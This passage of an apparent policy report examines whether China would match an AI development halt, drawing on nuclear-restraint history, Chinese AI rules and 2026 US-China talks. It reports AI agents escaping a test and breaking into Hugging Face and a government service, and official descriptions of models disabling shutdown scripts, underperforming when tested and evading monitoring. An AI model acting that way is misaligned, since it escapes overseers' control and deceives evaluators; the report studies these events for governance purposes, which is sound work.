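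The accident at Fukushima in March 2011 was harder to blame on a backward industry because it happened in Japan. Germany reacted most strongly among the larger nuclear countries. Months earlier, Angela Merkel's government had extended the working lives of the country's 17 reactors. Within days of the accident, it ordered the oldest ones offline. Eight reactors never returned to service, and parliament voted that summer to close the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, after a short extension during an energy crisis. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and an important state election two weeks after the accident, so officials had political reasons to change course even without learning much new about reactor safety.

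China suspended approvals for new reactors on 16 March 2011, five days after the earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident, and inspected its existing plants. Most reactors already under construction went ahead. In October 2012, the government resumed approvals under stricter safety standards, limiting them for the time being to coastal sites. It set a target of 58 gigawatts for 2020, below the 70 or more that officials had discussed before the accident, and reached about 50. From 2022 to 2025, it approved at least ten reactors a year.

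After the Fukushima accident in 2011, fewer reactors were started worldwide. Builders began work on about 15 in 2010, ten of them in China, but only four in 2011, none in China. By 2013 the number had recovered to ten. About 30 countries had nuclear power at the time of the accident, and only a few, including Germany and Switzerland, decided to give it up in response. The United States licensed new reactors in 2012, and the United Arab Emirates began building its first that year.

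No country gained a military advantage when Germany closed its reactors, so other governments could judge the danger without worrying about a race. Even so, most continued with nuclear power under tighter rules. An AI incident abroad seems likely to have a similar effect, with inspections and a delay of months or a year or two before development resumes. China's suspension of reactor approvals is a useful precedent because it was quick and did not depend on public protest or foreign pressure. It also shows that a pause in approvals need not mean a lasting change of policy.

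### What separated matched restraint from the rest?

The table compares the cases. For nuclear power, the response is that of other states in general.

| Case | What others could see | Cost of stopping | Military value of continuing for the rival | Conditional? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Large tests, but not all small underground ones | High | High | Yes | US matched after seven months; collapsed in 1961 |
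| US atmospheric pledge, 1963 | Nearly everything | Low, since underground tests continued | Low | Yes | Matched within weeks |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | Most tests, with inspections on offer | High | High | Yes at times, but weakly enforced | US carried on |
| US nuclear initiatives, 1991 | Bombers, but not the destruction of warheads | Low | Low, and the weapons were a liability | Mostly no | Matched in eight days; later compliance uncertain |
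| US biological renunciation, 1969 | Closed sites, but not the absence of secret ones | Low | Disputed | No | Secret Soviet expansion |
| German reactor closures, 2011 | Everything | High | None | No | Most states carried on |

The value of what a rival would have to give up fits these cases better than whether the first state's halt was conditional or visible. Rivals matched a halt quickly when both sides could stop something they no longer needed much. The United States could see that the Soviets had stopped testing in 1985, but it continued at a time when it wanted tests for new weapons. The Soviets matched both Kennedy's conditional pledge and Bush's unconditional cuts, so conditions do not explain the difference. The first moratorium does not fit the pattern, because both states gave up valuable tests for almost three years.

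McDonnell's study also covers the origins of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a failed proposal for mutual reconnaissance flights. It concludes that rivals are more likely to cooperate when neither expects the other to gain more, when leaders think in years or decades, and when cheating is hard to hide. The last two conditions were partly in place when the moratorium began, and it fell apart as they weakened.

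### How far do the comparisons carry over to AI?

A halt in AI would be harder to detect than a halt in nuclear tests. Explosions shake the ground and release radioactive material, while a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, since a laboratory can work on vaccines and weapons with similar equipment. But frontier training needs far more chips and electricity than a biological laboratory does, which gives outsiders more to look for. The experience of 1959 suggests that a small loss of confidence in inspectors' ability to check an AI agreement could cause it to collapse even if nobody cheats.

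A halt to frontier training would also be a bigger sacrifice than Kennedy or Bush made. They gave up activities at the edge of their nuclear programmes and kept the rest, while this halt would stop the main activity of the companies concerned, so it would be more like the full test moratoria. A government that wanted a step its rival could easily match could begin with something narrower that both sides already consider dangerous or of little use, as the superpowers did with atmospheric tests. That might build trust, but it would do less to reduce the danger that prompted the halt.

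The military value of continuing is higher for AI than in any of the cases where the rival matched quickly. Frontier models have uses in intelligence, cyber operations, weapons design and the economy, so a rival would expect to gain more by continuing than the Soviets could expect from keeping short-range warheads in 1991. Fear of the technology could outweigh that value. In 1991 the American and Soviet governments both thought they might lose control of the weapons. If Chinese and American leaders came to think the same about their most advanced models, matching a halt would mean giving up less than it appears to now.

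The use of conditions probably carries over best to AI, because a government can attach a condition to any kind of halt. Gorbachev's experience shows the risk of setting a condition and then ignoring it. The Soviet resumption of nuclear testing in 1961 suggests another problem: a state can honour a halt while preparing to end it. In AI, a state could prepare by building data centres, improving its data and running small experiments, all of which might be legal under a ban on large training runs. In Li Gan's model, a leader that halts keeps building data centres and later retakes the lead.

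These cases can't be used to calculate the odds of how a rival will respond. Five of the six rows involve the same two countries, and the cases influenced one another. Kennedy made his pledge after watching the first moratorium fail, and Gorbachev's moratorium came before the cuts of 1991. Historians also chose many of the cases because they were dramatic or well documented. McDonnell picked a mixture of successes and failures, which is a good way to study causes but not to measure how often restraint succeeds. Cases where a rival secretly exploited another state's restraint are especially easy to miss. If no one had defected from the Soviet biological programme in 1989, the Soviet Union might have seemed for some years longer to have matched Nixon's renunciation.

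## What does China's record of AI regulation show?

China has never had to respond to a halt in AI development abroad, but its own AI rules show what it has been willing to slow down and why. It has been writing binding rules since 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices the internet and usually issues AI rules jointly with other ministries.

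### The rules in order

| Subject | In force | Who has to comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Apps and websites that rank or recommend content | Register influential algorithms; let users switch off personalised recommendations |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Services that generate or alter text, images, voices or video, and their technology suppliers | Verify users' identities; label content that could mislead people |
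| Generative AI services | 15 August 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Use lawful training data; block illegal content; pass an assessment if the service could sway public opinion |
| Content labels | September 2025 | AI services, online platforms, app stores and people who post AI content | Add visible and hidden labels; check uploads for them |
| Humanlike AI companions | Drafted December 2025 | Public services that imitate a personality and interact emotionally | Watch for dependence; bring in a human when a user is in danger |

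The rules on recommendation algorithms dealt with complaints about Chinese apps. Companies may not use a customer's habits to charge an unfair price, and delivery platforms must protect couriers' pay and working hours when software assigns orders.

The generative AI rules go further, requiring services to uphold "core socialist values" and banning content that undermines social stability or promotes the overthrow of the socialist system. If a service produces illegal content, the company has to stop it, fix the model and report to the authorities. Regulators can also act against foreign services that break the rules.

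The CAC published draft rules on AI companions on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. Under the draft, a provider would have to remind users to take a break after two hours, hand the conversation to a person if a user threatened suicide, and get separate consent before training a model on what users had said.

In May 2026 the regulators issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), developers should get better at detecting, blocking and undoing improper behaviour by agents under the guidelines. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a risk and leave the final decision with the user. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment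 describes this as a move from regulating what AI says to regulating what it does.

Chinese courts hold makers of robots to a stricter liability standard than developers of AI software. Under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it is at fault, as Yablonskaya explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*.

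### How a chatbot gets approval

China has two registration procedures, which differ a good deal in strictness. One covers recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion, and it is closer to disclosure than to licensing. Within ten working days of launch, the company must register the algorithm by telling the CAC what it does and how the company has assessed it. The CAC then publishes a short summary.

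A public chatbot has to go through the stricter procedure before it launches. The company tests its model and sends the CAC's provincial office the results, details of its training data and its list of blocked keywords. Officials can put their own questions to the model and ask for changes before the file goes to Beijing. The official term is "filing", but in practice it is a licence, because companies wait for it to finish before they launch.

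A technical standard from February 2024 specifies the tests and lists 31 risks under five headings: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of others' rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and checks at least 1,000 answers, 90% of which must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether. People also inspect at least 4,000 items of training data, and 96% must pass.

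None of the 31 risks concerns a model that deceives its testers or copies itself to another computer. A model could pass with a perfect score and still be dangerous in the way that would lead a government to order a halt.

The first approvals came on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the generative AI rules took effect, and Baidu and several competitors opened their chatbots to the public that day. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the procedure. A product built on a model that already has approval needs only a simpler local registration. The system delays releases and makes companies spend money on censorship, but it has not kept many companies out of the market.

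Chinese companies can also suspend a service quickly. During the university entrance exam of June 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot switched off features that could have answered exam questions from a photograph. They did so simultaneously and nationwide, though only for a few days.

### Does any binding rule limit training?

None of these rules limits the compute a company may use for training or requires it to get permission before a large training run. The generative AI rules, including their requirements for training data, exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer their models to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train the most capable model in the world and use it internally for AI research without applying for approval.

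China's ethics review rules, in force since December 2023, are the closest it has to a control on AI development. Companies and research institutes must submit some projects to an ethics committee. Outside experts then review the more sensitive ones, including highly autonomous decision systems for dangerous settings and algorithms that could mobilise public opinion. A committee could in principle reject a project, but the committee normally belongs to the organisation proposing the project, and the rules set no capability level at which development must stop.

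Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed stricter rules in a 2023 draft AI law, which China specialists discussed in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). The government would keep a "negative list" of risky kinds of AI, and companies would need a permit to develop or sell anything on it. The state has not adopted the proposal, and in November 2026 China still had no national law devoted to AI, Caixin reported.

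China does have a voluntary code with a chapter on model development. A national standards committee, TC260, issued the latest version in September 2026 under the CAC's guidance. The law professor Wen Yuheng explained in a state television interview that the code is not compulsory but regulators can measure companies against it (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

Stopping frontier training would therefore require a new order. Beijing could probably enforce one, because it controls land and electricity for data centres and can pressure any large company. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted in The News International, thinks this authority may leave China better placed than the United States to respond to an AI disaster. Wang doubts that either government is ready for a real loss of control.

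### What official texts say about losing control

Chinese official texts are the best public evidence of how much Beijing fears losing control of AI, though officials write them partly for foreign readers.

TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, already said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration of goals and principles. The second version, released a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) take the second version as a sign of growing concern among China's technical experts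 and policy advisers.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is more concrete. It describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It warns that AI is starting to improve itself at an accelerating pace and that humans might lose the ability to predict or control where this leads. It proposes research into common international rules for catastrophic risks. But it also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks.

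China's leaders have used similar language. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that governments had to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns for an international halt, collected the statements to show that China might cooperate, so its selection leaves out much of the evidence that China might not.

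The strongest warning came on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In an essay on global AI governance, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people do not expect and even threaten human survival. A shorter article on *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage eleven days later.

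*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers translate the Chinese phrase as "intelligence burst", a looser term, and some take the essay as the journal's own view and see no change of policy. The passage is only a few lines long, and most of the essay is about poor countries' access to AI, fragmented international rules, and an unnamed country that imposes export controls.

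Qing Yuan recommends clear red lines, monitoring and emergency plans, but does not suggest slowing down. The essay says countries should begin by cooperating on subjects that are not sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This would be a surprisingly modest first step if Chinese leaders feared an imminent catastrophe. The essay says the reason for starting there is that rival blocs cannot yet agree on much else.

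Other Chinese institutions rate the danger lower. In late 2025, a large state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Companies sound more enthusiastic. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs notes.

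### Does China restrain its companies for domestic reasons?

One reading of this record is that Beijing regulates AI to protect its own social order and would do so whatever its rivals did. The dates strongly support this reading, because the rules on algorithms and synthetic media both came too early to be a response to a race over chatbots. The algorithm rules took effect nine months before ChatGPT's release. The CAC first drafted the synthetic media rules in January 2022 and issued the final text on 25 November, five days before the release.

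China also kept regulating AI when the United States deregulated. In March 2025, two months after President Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rules, China issued its labelling rules. Trump's decision had given Beijing a good excuse to drop them, so issuing them suggests that it doesn't regulate only when its rivals do.

The subjects of the rules also suggest that China was responding to domestic problems. They include unfair prices, overworked couriers, voice-cloning fraud, lonely users and political speech. The rules exempt models that never reach the public, which is hard to explain if regulators were mainly worried about dangerous capabilities but makes sense if they were worried about public opinion.

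This reading does not easily explain the changes of 2026. The guidelines for agents and the third framework deal with technical failures that have little to do with censorship. A purely domestic account also would not predict the warning from China's security minister, Chen Yixin, who wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times.

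Even if this reading of China's record is right, it is weaker evidence about a halt than it seems. A government that accepts some delay to keep chatbots from discussing forbidden subjects shows that it values political control, but it may value frontier capability just as much. Registering a chatbot also disrupts a company far less than stopping its next model would.

### Does competition loosen the rules?

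A second reading is that China relaxes its rules whenever they threaten to hold it back. The best evidence is from 2023, when the CAC published a draft of the generative AI rules on 11 April and the final text appeared three months later.

| Issue | April 2023 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the service is not open to the public |
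| Accuracy | Output has to be true and accurate | Companies take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Companies guarantee its truth and accuracy | Companies take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Forbidden output | Retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Fix promptly, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Assessment before launch | Every public service | Services that could sway or mobilise public opinion |
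| Users' identities | Companies verify them | Requirement dropped |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law applied | No separate fines; existing laws apply |

DigiChina describes the revision as significant, and nearly all the changes favoured companies. The final rules also include new passages encouraging work on chips, algorithms and shared compute. The CAC published the draft alone, but seven agencies issued the final text, including the economic planning agency and the science ministry, which both have a stake in growth. On 28 April, between the two versions and soon after ChatGPT had made Chinese companies look badly behind, the Politburo called for attention to the development of artificial general intelligence.

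But the draft was also impossible to comply with, because no developer can guarantee that a language model always tells the truth, or that everything in a training set of trillions of words is accurate. Chinese companies and lawyers pointed this out, and the economy was recovering poorly from the pandemic. Officials might have made most of the same changes even if China had had no foreign competitor. Of the changes, the explicit exemption for research looks most like a response to the race.

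China's proposed comprehensive AI law gives mixed evidence. In June 2023 and again in 2024, the State Council, China's cabinet, planned to submit a draft to the legislature. Its 2025 plan no longer listed the draft. By then Trump was back in office and DeepSeek had shown that Chinese companies could compete, so ministers may well have decided that a broad law would hold them back. They may also have found that the technology was changing too fast to write one.

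The AI law returned to the government's agenda in 2026. In the spring, the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up its research on AI legislation. Scholars at Zhejiang University published a draft law in October. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, promised to accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" legislation and to set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle, Caixin reported. Competition with the United States was at least as fierce in 2026 as in 2025, so if competition alone decided the matter, the law should have stayed off the agenda.

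Wang's announcement is not necessarily a promise of restraint, however, because it also covered laws to secure the supply of data, compute and algorithms. Such legislation could help companies as much as it limits them. China's revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has one clause on AI, which provides for both state support for research and computing infrastructure and stronger safety supervision.

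Competition can also make rules tighter. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that Beijing sees a decade-long contest over whose AI the developing world uses and who writes the rules. She thinks this explains Beijing's tighter regulation, its hard line on imports of Nvidia chips and its willingness to slow model releases. The chip policy is the strongest evidence of the three because it leaves Chinese laboratories with less compute in the short run, so Beijing will accept slower progress now in return for a stronger position later. Although Beijing's aim is to win the contest, this willingness to slow down is relevant to whether China would match another country's halt.

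### Do foreign events and foreign rules prompt Chinese ones?

The third reading is that China reacts to events abroad, and the release of ChatGPT is the obvious example. The CAC published its draft on generative AI 132 days after the release, although OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and the State Council announced its plan for an AI law two months after that. Chinese regulators knew that domestic companies were rushing to copy ChatGPT, so its release had created a problem for them at home.

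The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which began when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, is a better guide to how an incident might affect China's AI regulation. China responded in print within days. On 24 July, an article by Zhong Yan on *Qiushi*'s website treated loss of control as a real risk and called for limits on what agents may decide and for records of what they do. Seven weeks later, TC260 described this kind of escape in its new framework.

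Zhong's article also presents the break-in as an example of what happens when a country, in this case the United States, leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety. Zhong blames the leader's carelessness, as any follower that wants to keep developing AI would, and says outright that refusing to develop or use AI is never the answer.

The timing of the framework weakens the case for foreign influence. TC260 published the second version on 15 September 2025 and the third on 14 September 2026, both during the annual cybersecurity week. It would probably have published a new version anyway, and it had been writing about loss of control since 2024. The incident seems to have changed some of the framework's contents but not its schedule, and it did not lead to any binding limits.

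Foreign rules have had even less visible effect. China regulated recommendation algorithms before the European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022, and China's labelling duties took effect almost a year before the date the EU's AI Act had set for similar ones. Chinese scholars have studied European law, and the idea of grading AI systems by risk appears in both China and the EU. But Zhong criticises the EU for regulating so strictly that it hinders innovation. The record contains no clear case of China restricting its AI companies because another country had restricted its own.

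### What this suggests about a halt

Domestic worries explain most of what Beijing chose to regulate. Economic ambition helps explain why the final rules were weaker than the drafts. Foreign events seem to affect when officials focus on AI's dangers and which ones they describe.

China's record suggests that if an American AI system caused serious damage, Chinese state media would comment within days and blame American companies. Regulators might then inspect domestic services, tighten the tests for agents and hold back some releases, and new technical standards would follow over the next few months. Frontier training would most likely continue. If Washington also halted AI development at American companies, Beijing would have another reason to investigate the danger, but nothing in its rules so far suggests it would do the same. Beijing dismissed the slowdown that American executives proposed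 in September 2026, and at that month's summit the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents but not on a slowdown (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

This prediction is weaker than it looks, because China wrote all of these rules while American companies were racing ahead. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a country keeps developing AI if its rival does, so only a real American halt, or a credible offer of one, would show which game China is playing.

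China has also been behind the United States for the whole period, so a limit on training would have set it back further without removing the danger from stronger American models. If Chinese laboratories caught up during an American halt, the most dangerous systems might be China's own, and officials who care so much about control at home would have to consider that danger for the first time. The record also covers only published rules. A Chinese ministry can change a company's plans with a phone call, so an order to slow down might never be published.

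The comprehensive law could provide better evidence before any halt. If the draft requires a permit to train models above some capability threshold, as the scholars' negative list could have done in 2023, Beijing will have created a way to stop frontier development and shown some willingness to use it. If the draft again exempts everything companies do before releasing a model, a Chinese halt would still depend on an emergency decision by the leadership.

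## How have governments responded to AI incidents and halts abroad?

Since 2023, governments have blocked several AI services. In 2026 they also had to respond to AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers, companies that paused training, and executives who called for a general slowdown. No state halted frontier development in any of these cases, so they show how governments react to incidents and proposals but give only indirect evidence of how a rival would respond to a real halt.

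### Bans on single services

| Service and complaint | First to stop it | Who followed | When it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: unlawful use of personal data, no age check | Italy, 31 March 2023 | No other Western country | 28 April 2023 |
| DeepSeek's app: personal data sent to China | Italy, 30 January 2025 | South Korea stopped new downloads in February; Taiwan, Australia and others banned the app from official devices | South Korea allowed downloads again in April 2025 |
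| Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI: sexualised images of real people | Indonesia, 10 January 2026 | Malaysia the next day, the Philippines within a week | In all three countries by 1 February 2026 |

Within two weeks of Italy's order against ChatGPT, regulators in Canada and Spain had opened investigations and the EU's data protection authorities had set up a joint task force, but none of them blocked the service. OpenAI brought ChatGPT back to Italy after four weeks, with clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data, and an age check.

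Italy's ban on ChatGPT did the country little harm. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tracked more than 8,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to bypass internet blocks.

Taiwan and Australia restricted DeepSeek within a week of Italy, mainly because they worried about who would hold officials' data. Most governments left private citizens free to use the app, and anyone could still download the model's weights. Malaysia restricted Grok just a day after Indonesia did. Both governments could see the same offensive images, and their citizens still had many other chatbots to use. Britain and the EU opened investigations instead.

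These governments blocked a foreign product, and none of them stopped a frontier developer of its own. The companies wanted their users back, so they had a reason to fix the problem. The bans fit the Cold War pattern in which states copied restraint quickly when they had little to lose, but they are almost no evidence of how a state would act if it had to give up its own best laboratory.

### The July break-in and the training pauses

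In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. OpenAI has since said that in June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

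After the July incidents, both companies paused training on their new models. They had largely restarted by mid-September, so a rival had at most about two months to exploit the pauses. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that neither company formally committed to slowing down. Both said they favoured a coordinated slowdown, and they endorsed a letter from more than 1,300 AI company employees asking the US government to support international efforts to pace the technology.

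The US government began restraining its own companies before the break-in became public. It created a framework for frontier models under an executive order of 2 June and kept the terms secret. The framework is officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress calls it a de facto licensing system. Officials also used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Because the framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, Chinese developers faced fewer restrictions in the United States than American developers.

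This export control was probably the closest any state came to halting AI development in 2026. It stopped the sale of finished models but did not prevent companies from training new ones.

Chinese companies did not pause in return. Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis that placed the summer's open-weight releases, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, close to the best American models. But the developers must have started training most of these models before July, so the releases are evidence that China carried on as planned, but not that it sped up because American companies had paused.

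State governments led the American response to the break-in itself. Several state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and some members of Congress demanded hearings. By mid-September it was still unclear whether the federal government was investigating the company.

### A slowdown proposal with chip controls attached

Around the beginning of September, as US-China talks approached, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions. According to the Center for American Progress, the post called for the two governments to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. It also called for Washington to show that any rules would bind American companies, for example by investigating Anthropic and having outsiders audit it. The Chinese side raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation,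 of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This falls far short of an offer to slow down, but it suggests that Beijing had not ruled out all restraint.

On 8 September, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and head of the American delegation, rejected a halt. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The policy institute points out that this reason does not settle what the United States would do if China were willing to pause.

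Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the AI industry had to slow itself down. In it, he also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and block Chinese companies' remote access to data centres abroad. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company had also scaled back its work.

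In Anthropic's view, the two halves of the proposal belong together because tighter chip controls would slow China's progress in catching up, so American companies could slow down for longer without losing the lead. Beijing sees the same plan as a permanent disadvantage for China with nothing in return. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

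*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry treated Amodei's essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony". The *Global Times* collected similar views from three researchers. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Both objections are fair regardless of how serious the danger from AI is.

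The foreign ministry was less specific. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only get in the way of sound global governance of AI. He did not say whether China would accept a slowdown on other terms.

*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that on the same day, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. A day later, Speaker Johnson argued that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Bessent said that laboratories should answer for what they create, but that the United States had to stay ahead. Trump also told reporters in Ireland that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

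American leaders refused to stop because they expected China to continue, while Chinese officials treated American talk of stopping as a way to hold China back. Neither government had offered to stop if the other did. Their statements fit either a stag hunt without trust or a deadlock. Such an offer would help tell the two apart, because a government in a deadlock would refuse it even with good verification.

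The clearest call to accelerate came from a company chairman, Huawei's Eric Xu. In *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026), he argues that Chinese laboratories cannot yet perceive the risks that American ones report, and should therefore build faster. Huawei makes AI chips, so it would profit if they did. Still, the argument is worth taking seriously because it gives a country that is behind a reason other than greed to continue. If some dangers appear only in the strongest models, that country has to rely on its rival's reports of them. By the same reasoning, Chinese developers should become more worried as they catch up.

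### The agreement of 26 September

Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI at their Beijing summit in May, two months before the Hugging Face incident, but they signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Officials discussed the subject again on the weekend of 19 September, during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*).

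Two days later, *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), in the newspaper 星島日報, reported Bessent's account that the governments had agreed to open a hotline for AI safety incidents and hoped to agree on the main risks, including agents that escape human control. Before the talks, the United States had also suggested that American and Chinese laboratories police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks.

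Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September both governments published their agreement to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. They did not agree to slow development, limit training or inspect each other's laboratories. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

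The two governments described the agreement in different terms. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence". The difference is mostly cosmetic, but it could become a problem if one government thinks the dialogue covers every AI system and the other thinks it covers only the most advanced.

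*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes American officials discussing safeguards with China while Trump was rejecting them in public. His posts in mid-September did not reveal these negotiations, but observers who looked only at the negotiations would have overestimated how much the United States was prepared to give up.

### Did the November round take place?

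Bessent set out the American plans for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and discuss how to keep human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the incident channel would let either government warn the other directly. Bessent also said the two countries' interests would not always coincide. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plans included no commitment to slow down.

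On 16 November, the United States announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Trump told NBC they had agreed that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress AI. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

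It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. The governments had announced no separate date for it by 17 November. A week later, the caption to an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the round as planned for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced a formal session. Missing the date would not mean the dialogue had failed, but it would be a poor start for an arrangement meant to work within hours of an emergency.

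Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might start with easy subjects to build trust.

### What counts as a reportable incident?

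The governments have not published a definition of the incidents they must report to each other. In mid-November, EconoTimes found that they also had not said who would staff the channel or what a government should do after it receives an alert. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

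The definition of an incident strongly affects which of the 2026 cases the channel would cover. In July, an American company's agents broke into a platform run by another American company. If the channel covers only incidents that affect the other country, the United States would not have had to tell China about that break-in, the year's most important warning. If an American agent accidentally entered a Chinese company's network during a test, almost any definition would cover it, and an early call might persuade Beijing that the intrusion was not an American cyberattack.

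A dangerous event that never leaves the laboratory would be the hardest case. Suppose a model disabled its monitoring and engineers caught it before it reached the internet. Other developers would benefit from a report of the event, but the report would also reveal what the model could do. A government would also have to learn about the event from a company with its own reasons to keep quiet. A channel limited to emergencies might still prevent a crisis, but it would give a rival less evidence about whether its own models were safe.

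Some people on the Chinese side want to settle these questions. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天, quotes a person involved in the negotiations as saying that the September talks ran short of time and that the two countries left the specifics for November. They would need to agree on what makes a risk "major" and which behaviours count as a serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report.

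The commentary sensibly argues for keeping records because nobody can study how incidents develop if they go unreported. It also calls for more countries to take part, and cites California state senator Jerry McNerney's suggestion that his state could move first because federal cooperation might be slow. Although California can regulate companies on its territory, it cannot notify Beijing on behalf of the United States.

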